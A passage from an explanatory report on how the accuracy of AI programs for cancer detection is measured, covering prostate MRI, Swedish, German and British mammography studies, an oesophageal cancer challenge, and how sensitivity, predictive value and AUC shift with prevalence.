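| Cancers missed | 33 | 72 |
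| False alarms | 102 | 81 |

The radiologists' accuracy was two percentage points higher than the program's, but calling every man positive would have been more accurate than either, at 86.5%. The program missed 39 more cancers and raised 21 fewer false alarms, so most people would prefer the radiologists at these thresholds. However, the two are about equally good at distinguishing men with cancer from men without it. Their AUCs did not differ clearly, and the sum of z(sensitivity) and z(specificity), which measures this ability on the textbook ROC curve, is 0.94 for the radiologists and 1.03 for the program. A lower threshold for the program might have removed most of the difference in missed cancers.

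ProAI, a program registered in China, did well in a larger and more realistic test. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports an AUC of 0.93 on scans from other centres, comparable to PI-RADS, and 0.92 when hospitals used it on 1,978 consecutive scans. Its AUC fell to 0.83 on one public collection, so a good average across several sources doesn't guarantee good performance on a new one.

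The PI-CAI group later tested its classifier as an aid to radiologists. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that 61 radiologists in 17 countries had higher sensitivity and specificity with the classifier's help, and that the less expert readers improved most. This is better evidence than DermaSensor produced, because changing the threshold alone can't raise both measures. But the radiologists were again reading old scans for a study, so the result doesn't settle how much the classifier would help a hospital team with the patient's full history.

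*Evaluating an AI-driven triaging workflow for MRI-based clinically significant prostate cancer diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated workflow in which the classifier settled 195 of 400 scans, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 89.5% and 79.1% from the original test, because a triage program leaves the doubtful scans to radiologists and is scored only on the easier ones.

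The most direct test of whether PI-CAI's result holds elsewhere will be the group's successor study. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the study's protocol, describes a faster classifier trained on 18,371 scans and a plan to test it on 2,010 men from three trials in 12 countries. The results do not appear to be out yet.

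This time the researchers will mainly test "interchangeability" rather than accuracy. The classifier must agree with the diagnosis reached in practice at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, again with a margin of five points. They chose this test because between 33% and 67% of the men in the three trials had a negative scan and no biopsy or follow-up to confirm it, and leaving them out would distort the comparison. For these men, the diagnosis is the consensus of at least two expert radiologists, so the test can include everybody but measures only agreement with experts where the scan was never checked. Saha and colleagues urge caution in interpreting it, and plan to estimate accuracy as a secondary result with a statistical correction for the missing biopsies.

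### How common are sound comparisons?

PI-CAI is unusual in its size and in having two human comparisons. *A rapid review exploring the effectiveness of artificial intelligence for cancer diagnosis* (Wale, Shaw and colleagues, 2023), written for the Welsh health service, found 92 comparative studies of AI in cancer imaging published between 2018 and June 2023. In 52 of them, the programs were still in early development. It examined in detail 28 studies of established programs for breast, lung and prostate cancer. Half of the 28 compared a program with human readers or another diagnostic method, and most results favoured the program, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Only one study tested a program on sale in the UK, and none reported what happened to patients.

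An Oxford review covers the other common design, in which radiologists read scans with and without a program's help. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found 34 such studies and had concerns about bias in 17. The median study had five or six readers and about 160 cases, and on average 49% of the cases were cancer. Across the studies that could be combined, pooled sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% with the program's help, and pooled specificity rose from 82% to 87%. These results are encouraging, but having a few radiologists read a set of cases in which about half are cancer is very different from routine practice. In four of the studies, the readers revised their first answer after seeing the program's, so some of the gain could come from looking at the scans twice.

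Better reporting would at least make these weaknesses easier to see. In September 2025 an international group published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. Under STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence), researchers should state their hypotheses, what the program is meant to be used for and how it would fit into existing or new clinical work.

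STARD-AI builds on a general checklist for diagnostic tests from 2015, which already covered much of what a reader needs to judge a comparison like PI-CAI. Under the 2015 checklist, researchers report how many results were right and wrong against the reference standard, which thresholds they used and whether they chose them in advance, and what clinical information was available to the people interpreting the test. A study can report all of this accurately and still have compared a program with radiologists who lacked the patient's history.

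## Breast screening in Sweden: measuring sensitivity when cancer is rare

In most of the studies so far, a program and a physician judged the same cases separately. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) had them work together. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists supported by a commercial program or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the Lancet in January 2026, reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

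Fewer than one woman in 100 was diagnosed with cancer during the trial, and about 98 in 100 had a normal screening result and no biopsy. The researchers therefore had to wait for missed cancers to be diagnosed. Sensitivity measured this way can rise even if screening misses as many cancers as before.

### One reader or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one, because a second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks. Double reading takes a lot of time, most of it spent on normal images.

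In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score.

| Score | Approximate share of women | Radiologists reading | What the program showed them |
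|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists first looked at each image without the marks. The program also flagged the 1% of women with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall them for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, a second reader could see the first reader's decision, and two radiologists could meet to settle difficult cases.

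The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, so the 80.5% is the sensitivity of the program and 16 radiologists at one hospital working together under set rules for dividing the work. The researchers introduced the marks, the scores and the instruction about the top 1% all at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the result.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that this version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and 45.0% of those diagnosed between screenings. If those rates held in MASAI's standard group, using the program alone and recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have found about 76% of the cancers, slightly more than the two radiologists did. But it would have meant recalling about 10% of women instead of 2%.

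### Waiting for missed cancers

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. MASAI counted interval cancers as false negatives. It counted women as true negatives if they had a normal result and no cancer diagnosis during about two years of follow-up.

This reference standard doesn't depend on anyone's second opinion of the same image. But some interval cancers aren't radiologists' mistakes, because the tumours grew after the screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms for 46 interval cancers. They judged that eight had clearly been missed, 19 had shown slight signs and 19 had not been visible. If the same share of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group were invisible, even a flawless reader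 would have found only about 89% of the group's 355 known cancers.

Follow-up also fails to reveal some missed cancers. A slow-growing tumour may be visible on a mammogram but cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it. If a trial's follow-up ends before that screening, the woman is counted as a true negative.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google program on the mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next round of screening, which Britain offers every three years.

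| When the cancer was diagnosed | Cancers | Share flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All three | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The same verdicts on the same mammograms give a sensitivity of 91% if only the cancers in the first row are counted, about 73% if the first two rows are counted, as in MASAI, and 54% if all the cancers are counted. Sensitivities from two screening studies are therefore comparable only if both followed the women for a similar time and counted the same kinds of cancer. The program's 54.1% was a good result, because the first human reader in the British study had a sensitivity of only 43.7% when all the cancers were counted.

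### Nearly equal accuracy

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the numbers of recalls and of cancers found at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers. Together, these numbers are enough to fill in both two-by-two tables.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
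|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening (true positives) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (false negatives) | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Women correctly cleared (true negatives) | 51,851 | 51,752 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Accuracy | 98.39% | 98.38% |

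Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, yet accuracy in the two groups differed by about one woman in 8,000. Radiologists made 854 errors with the program and 858 without it. Clearing every woman without looking at her mammogram would have been more accurate in both groups, at 99.2% in one and 99.3% in the other.

The AI-supported group's sensitivity was calculated from only 420 cancers, so its published 95% interval is 7.8 percentage points wide (76.4% to 84.2%), compared with 0.2 points for specificity.

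### More cancers found or fewer missed?

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. In the standard group there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the AI-supported group would have had about 93 instead of 82, and its sensitivity would have been

338 / (338 + 93.3) = 78.4%

About 4.6 of the 6.7 points of improvement would therefore remain if AI-supported reading had not prevented a single interval cancer.

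The other two points depend on a fall in interval cancers that may be due to chance. The rate with AI support was 1.55 per 1,000, or 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The upper limit was just within the trial's non-inferiority margin, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

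Accounts of the trial describe this reduction differently. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls it nonsignificant. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls it a clinically relevant improvement.

Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers per woman. After two years, the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355, a gap of about 64 after adjusting for the slight difference in group size. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 2% of such trials. Most of the extra cancers probably had equivalents in the standard group that had not yet been diagnosed. A woman with such a tumour counts as a true positive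 if it was found in the AI-supported group and as a true negative if it went undiagnosed in the standard group, which is also why the extra detections barely changed accuracy.

The size of the real improvement depends on how those tumours would have developed. The next table compares the published result with the results under two extreme assumptions.

| Assumption about the 64 extra cancers | Sensitivity, AI-supported | Sensitivity, standard |
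|---|---|---|
| As published | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| All were overdiagnosed and should not count | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| All mattered, and standard reading missed just as many | 80.5% | 62.6% |

The improvement could therefore be as small as 3 points or as large as 18, before allowing for chance. The published p-value for the difference in sensitivity (0.031) does not reflect this uncertainty, because it was calculated as if each group's own count of cancers were complete.

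### How dangerous were the extra cancers?

The types of cancer help narrow this down. In situ cancers, such as DCIS, are the least advanced. Among invasive cancers, the luminal A subtype usually grows slowly, while the other subtypes tend to be more aggressive. The following differences between the groups come from the published counts, some of them by subtraction.

| | Found at screening with AI support, compared with standard reading | Interval cancers, AI-supported and standard |
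|---|---|---|
| In situ | 23 more | 7 and 4 |
| Invasive, luminal A or subtype unknown | 32 more | 32 and 30 |
| Invasive, other subtypes | 21 more | 43 and 59 |
| All | 76 more | 82 and 93 |

Radiologists with the program found 21 more cancers of aggressive subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI support caught dangerous cancers in time, though the numbers are small. A simple calculation gives a ratio of 0.73 for these interval cancers with AI support versus without it, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so even this reduction could be due to chance.

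The other 55 extra cancers were of types for which interval cancers did not fall. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* links this pattern to concern about overdiagnosis. The pattern doesn't prove that the cancers were harmless, since a slow-growing tumour can take more than two years to cause symptoms. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become invasive, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase.

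The tumour sizes suggest a real benefit. AI-supported reading found 58 more invasive cancers measuring 20 mm or less but only 53 more invasive cancers overall, so it apparently found slightly fewer large ones. The number of large interval cancers also fell, from 48 to 38. If AI-supported reading had only found extra harmless tumours, the number of large cancers should have stayed about the same.

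Sensitivity is a poor measure of how well screening finds in situ cancers. Radiologists with the program found 68 and those without it found 45, yet the sensitivities calculated from the table are 91% and 92%. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so the ones that screening misses seldom turn up as interval cancers, and screening could miss most of them and still have a calculated sensitivity of about 90%.

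The investigators view the results favourably overall. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The counts are consistent with this, but the paper presents them only as a description, and they can't support a claim as strong as "led to". In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång also says that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. If so, the trial hasn't yet shown that AI support would reduce deaths, because the interval cancer rate did not clearly change.

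The evidence that AI saves work is stronger. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group than in the standard group (61,248 against 109,692), with no more interval cancers and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial used one reading centre and one type of mammography machine, and its recall rate was unusually low, so other countries may not get the same result. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, and Jessie Gommers, the paper's first author, says the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

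### Germany's PRAIM study

A larger German study, PRAIM, found a similar rise in cancers detected but could not report sensitivity. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could choose to use the program Vara, which labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that Vara rated highly suspicious, the program displayed an alert suggesting a second look. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

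The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These figures are adjusted because some radiologists used the program's viewer for mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The recall rate was higher with the program before adjustment, at 44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000, and slightly lower after it, at 37.4 against 38.3. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and got similar answers, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

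A detection rate is the number of cancers per 1,000 women multiplied by sensitivity, and without follow-up nobody knows the number of cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites earlier German data in which screening found about 71% of cancers. If that was also true of PRAIM's comparison group, screening missed about 2.3 cancers per 1,000 women in that group. The detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with the program would then mean a sensitivity of 83% if every extra cancer would otherwise have been an interval cancer, but only 74% if none would have been.

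About 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were in situ (0.6 of 1 per 1,000 women), compared with about 30% in MASAI (23 of 76). The rise in invasive cancers in PRAIM, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that the program finds more of the dangerous cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to count interval cancers.

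### How two readers combine

A program and a radiologist can form a team in many ways. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, analyse two simple ones. In a rule-out design, the program clears the cases below its threshold and the radiologist reads the rest, so a woman is recalled only if both flag her mammogram. In a rule-in design, she is recalled if either does. The sensitivities are:

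rule-out sensitivity = share of cancers that both flag

rule-in sensitivity = program's sensitivity + radiologist's sensitivity − share of cancers that both flag

Replacing "cancers" with "healthy women" in the same formulas gives the false-positive rates. The team's performance therefore depends on how often the program and the radiologist flag the same cases, as well as on their separate scores.

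Mastrianni and colleagues tested this on several collections of mammograms, including 390 images from Emory University in Atlanta, 119 of them with cancer. The table shows their results at one of the program's thresholds. Two of the rows are calculated from the formulas.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Program alone | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| Rule-out, calculated as if their verdicts were unrelated | 64.9% | 88.4% |
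| Rule-out, actual verdicts | 69.7% | 88.2% |
| Rule-in, calculated from the actual verdicts | 91.6% | 38.6% |

Ruling out caused fewer missed cancers than it would have if the verdicts were unrelated, because the program and the radiologist tended to flag the same cancers. But when both flag the same healthy women, a rule-out team does worse, because the program fails to remove the radiologist's false alarms. For a rule-in team, both effects are reversed, and the program adds little unless it finds cancers that the radiologist misses.

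On a Swedish collection, combining the program with a radiologist was close to ideal for ruling out cancer. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 for cancers and only 0.07 for healthy women. When the threshold was set so that the program cleared half of the healthy women, specificity rose by four to seven percentage points, depending on breast density, while sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points.

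These calculations assume that radiologists would make the same decisions after the program had removed the easiest cases. Mastrianni and colleagues consider that unlikely, since radiologists adjust their thresholds to how common they expect cancer to be. A rule-out team also can't find any cancer that its radiologist would miss, unless the radiologist becomes more willing to recall patients.

In MASAI, which used neither design, a low score meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and a high score gave the radiologists extra information that they could overrule. Studies that combine radiologists and AI in different ways measure different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* therefore advised readers not to use the pooled detection ratio of 1.13 that it calculated from MASAI and two other prospective studies.

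### The NHS study of AI as second reader

British screening comes closer to a rule-in design followed by a human check. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, further readers settle the case by arbitration. Some centres also send cases that both readers flagged to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with the Google program on past mammograms from two London centres. The study included 45,602 women after exclusions. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases.

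The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, so all the sensitivities are low.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the team with the program flagged 32.4% of the future interval cancers, about twice as many as the two human readers. After arbitration, 8.8% remained flagged, compared with 5.9% for the two human readers. The program had found different cancers than the first reader did, as a good rule-in partner should, but the arbitrators dismissed most of those findings.

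The arbitrators overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. It would be unfair to call all of these human mistakes, because the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those 84 the program had marked only the wrong places. The arbitrators also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the program's 3,124 false alarms. Many of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the program could not.

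Without arbitration, the results would have looked more impressive. Kelly and colleagues simulated the same replacement at five services and estimated that it would increase detection by about 18% to 20%. After real arbitration in the London study, the detection rates were 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%, so Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%.

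Human reviewers also dismissed most of a program's extra flags in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which a program sent 1,345 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

A team's results can also change because the program's threshold no longer suits the images. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google program at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from about eight years earlier. At the two services that ran these sites, the program flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. They suspect that newer mammography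 machines, changes in the readers' habits and a different mix of cases all contributed to the mismatch.

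## Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus: the same classifier under two case mixes

MASAI and PRAIM could not change the share of women with cancer, but a competition can vary the share of abnormal images and compare the scores. RARE25, a challenge on early cancer of the oesophagus, scored 11 programs twice on the same hidden images, once with one abnormal image in every eight and once with about one in a hundred. The winning program found 90% of the abnormal images both times, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 32% to 3.5%.

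### The RARE25 challenge

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus. It develops in some people with long-standing acid reflux and raises their risk of a cancer called oesophageal adenocarcinoma, though well under 1% of patients develop it in any one year. Patients have regular endoscopies, in which a physician passes a camera down the throat and looks for neoplasia, which here means early cancer or dysplasia (abnormal tissue that can become cancer). Physicians can usually treat neoplasia at this stage through the endoscope, without removing the oesophagus. Survival is much worse once the cancer is advanced.

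Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe the challenge in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. They gave developers 3,095 images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of them with neoplasia. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia. Neoplasia appears in 12.2% of these test images, more than in routine surveillance, although Jaspers and colleagues write that the set reflects the low prevalence found there. Only the resampled version comes close to real conditions. To make it, they kept all the normal images and drew about 232 neoplastic ones at random, one for every 100 normal images, and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

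The main measure was the positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity. Because the sensitivity was fixed, as in one of PI-CAI's comparisons, the programs were ranked by how few normal images they flagged. The winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 neural networks.

### One false-positive rate, two predictive values

On the full test set, IMSY's positive predictive value was 32.0%. The false-positive rate follows from this. Finding 90% of 3,232 neoplastic images means 2,909 true positives. If those are 32.0% of all alarms, there were about 9,090 alarms, of which 6,181 were false:

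false-positive rate = 6,181 / 23,176 = 26.7%

The resampled sets contain the same 23,176 normal images, so at the same threshold the program raises the same 6,181 false alarms. But they now contain only 232 neoplastic images.

| | Full test set | 100 normal images per neoplastic one |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 2,909 | 209 |
| False negatives | 323 | 23 |
| False positives | 6,181 | 6,181 |
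| True negatives | 16,995 | 16,995 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.1% | 99.9% |

The published median for the resampled sets is 3.5%. The small difference probably arises because each sample needs a slightly different threshold to reach 90% sensitivity.

A positive result multiplies the odds of neoplasia by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For IMSY, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.267, or about 3.4, in both case mixes. In the full set, the odds start at 1 to 7.2 and rise to 1 to 2.1, which is a probability of 32%. In the resampled sets, they start at 1 to 100 and rise to only 1 to 30. To keep a predictive value of 32% there, the program would need a false-positive rate of 1.9% at the same 90% sensitivity.

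IMSY's AUC of 0.92 on the full set and the 3.5% figure reflect much the same performance, although the AUC sounds far better. A textbook ROC curve with an AUC of 0.92 has a false-positive rate of about 24% at 90% sensitivity, close to the 27% calculated here.

All these rates are per image, and a physician takes many images of each patient. If an endoscopy of a healthy lining produced 20 images, the program would flag about five of them on average. Several images may show the same patient's neoplasia, so the program could find more than 90% of patients with neoplasia if one flagged image were enough to make the physician look again.

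Most of the other programs did much worse. IMSY's predictive value on the full set was 52% higher than the fifth-placed team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. This implies predictive values of about 21% for the fifth team and 14% for the tenth, with false-positive rates of about 47% and 77%. Flagging images at random would give a predictive value of 12%.

### What 97% accuracy left out

Before the final test, the teams had only a few neoplastic images on which to judge their programs. SAINTS, a team from the University of York, held back a fifth of the training images for this and reported an accuracy of 97.25%, with a sensitivity of 66%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 619 images, 32 of them neoplastic, on which calling every image normal would have been 94.8% accurate.

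SAINTS also reported the predictive value at 90% sensitivity, so the counts at that lower threshold can be worked out too.

| | First threshold | Threshold for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplastic images found (of 32) | 21 | 29 |
| False alarms (of 587) | 6 | 297 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 51.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 77.8% | 8.9% |

The program could find eight more neoplastic images only by raising 291 more false alarms. The high accuracy at the first threshold did not reflect this trade-off because it depended mostly on specificity. The 66% sensitivity is also uncertain because there were only 32 neoplastic images (Wilson interval 48% to 80%).

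### The precision-recall curve

A ROC curve does not show what fraction of alarms are false, so researchers often also plot a precision-recall curve, with sensitivity (recall) on the horizontal axis and positive predictive value (precision) on the vertical. The invented scores that illustrated the ROC curve, with 100 severe patients among 1,000, can also show how the precision-recall curve changes with prevalence.

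| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 77% | 23% |
| 60% | 4% | 63% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 7% |
| 90% | 25% | 29% | 3.5% |
| 98% | 50% | 18% | 1.9% |

The first two columns give the ROC curve, which is the same at both prevalences. The precision-recall curve drops at every point when severe cases become rarer, so the area under it shrinks. A program that guesses at random has a flat precision-recall curve whose height equals the prevalence, so its area is 0.12 on the full RARE25 test set and 0.01 on the resampled ones. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing in a balanced test, but very good when one image in a hundred is positive.

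The two areas are easier to compare as averages. If the threshold is set at the score of each neoplastic image in turn, the AUC is the average of the resulting specificities, and the area under the precision-recall curve is the average of the resulting positive predictive values. This restates a theorem that McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*.

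On the full test set, IMSY also had the largest precision-recall area, at 0.822. In the resampled sets, its area fell to just under 0.5, and UT, a team from the University of Tokyo, had the largest median area, at 0.532. By this measure, UT ranked first in 58.0% of the 1,000 resampled sets, the South Korean team MEDAI in 40.2%, and IMSY in at most 0.4%. But IMSY ranked first in about 60% of the same sets by AUC and by predictive value at 90% sensitivity.

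When cancer is rarer, a different program can score best even if the programs stay the same. In a simplified example of this, each program has only two thresholds, one that finds half of the cancers and one that finds them all.

| | False-positive rate, half found | False-positive rate, all found | Average precision, 7 normal per cancer | Average precision, 100 normal per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
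| Program A | 1% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Program B | 4% | 8% | 64% | 11% |

Program A is very good at finding the obvious cancers and poor at finding the rest. When cancers are rare, even a 4% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones, so A's fewer false positives at low sensitivity matter more than B's large advantage at high sensitivity. B is still the better choice for a clinic that wants to find nearly every cancer. UT's program may have resembled A. IMSY had trained half of its networks to optimise predictive value at 90% sensitivity.

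When two programs have the same sensitivity, the one that raises fewer false alarms has the higher predictive value in any case mix, so prevalence can't change their order in this way.

### Which area to report

McDermott and colleagues argue against the common belief that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim, 167 of them without citing anyone. Suppose a program scores a normal image just above a neoplastic one, and a developer corrects the order of that pair. The AUC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is on the scale, but the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top.

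McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for cancer screening, because the cases a program is likely to miss are those with low scores. They would use the precision-recall area when only the top of the list matters, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials. They also found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area made the program worse at ranking cases in the 1% group. On real data, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences.

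Supporters of the precision-recall area object that the AUC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare, and IMSY's 0.92 is a good example. McDermott and colleagues reply that how high a score is doesn't matter when choosing between programs. That seems right for a developer comparing two versions. But a hospital deciding whether to use a program at all needs to know how many false alarms to expect, and neither the AUC nor the precision-recall area gives that number.

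*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis from a consortium of more than 70 experts, takes a middle position. It makes the AUC the default because it is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on prevalence, but allows average precision, a common way of calculating the area under the precision-recall curve, when the classes are very unequal in size. It advises against relying on any single measure. Accuracy and other measures that depend on prevalence are acceptable if the test set has the same prevalence as the population of interest, but misleading when comparing results from test sets with different prevalences.

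If a clinic needs a certain sensitivity, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend reporting the specificity at that sensitivity, using a threshold set on separate data. RARE25's three measures come from their framework, but its thresholds for 90% sensitivity seem to have been set on the test images. A hospital that set its threshold beforehand might get worse results, as with PI-CAI's matched thresholds. Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn against treating several images of one patient as independent. RARE25's published uncertainty estimates come from resampling single images, so they are probably too small.

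### Physicians who rarely see a cancer

RARE25 did not test physicians, so it can't show whether an endoscopist would do better. Such a test would be hard to design, because changing the share of neoplastic images can change how carefully people look at each one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment on visual search, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

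Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 showing cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists under invented patient names. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

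| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 88% |
| Specificity | 80% | 73% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. Chance could explain the difference in specificity, but not the difference in sensitivity.

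The simplest explanation is a change of threshold. People who seldom see a cancer need more evidence before they call something one, and they stop searching sooner. But a change of threshold alone doesn't fit the averages very well. On a textbook ROC curve through the clinic's result, a sensitivity of 88% would come with a specificity of only 58%. The laboratory readers' specificity was 73%, so they may also have read more attentively. However, the clinic's specificity comes from just 50 normal mammograms. If its true value were nearer 89%, the top of its Wilson interval, a change of threshold would be enough to explain the difference.

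The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic the radiologists believed they were treating patients, while in the laboratory they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, yet they missed more cancers there. The researchers acknowledge that an experiment varying only prevalence is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

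Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), a study led by David Gur, nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Although the test set contained extra cancers, the radiologists did better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinical results were also more alike.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that radiologists in two earlier studies had a higher sensitivity in the clinic because they had help there that the laboratory lacked, such as ultrasound images or a computer program. In their own study, ten Australian readers had the same kind of information in both settings, except in one condition without earlier mammograms, and tended to do better on the test sets. But Soh and colleagues had designed each set to include ten cancers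 that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, so the clinical sensitivity was bound to be about 50%. A reader who usually finds more than half of all cancers would probably improve on that in a second reading, even with no change in attention.

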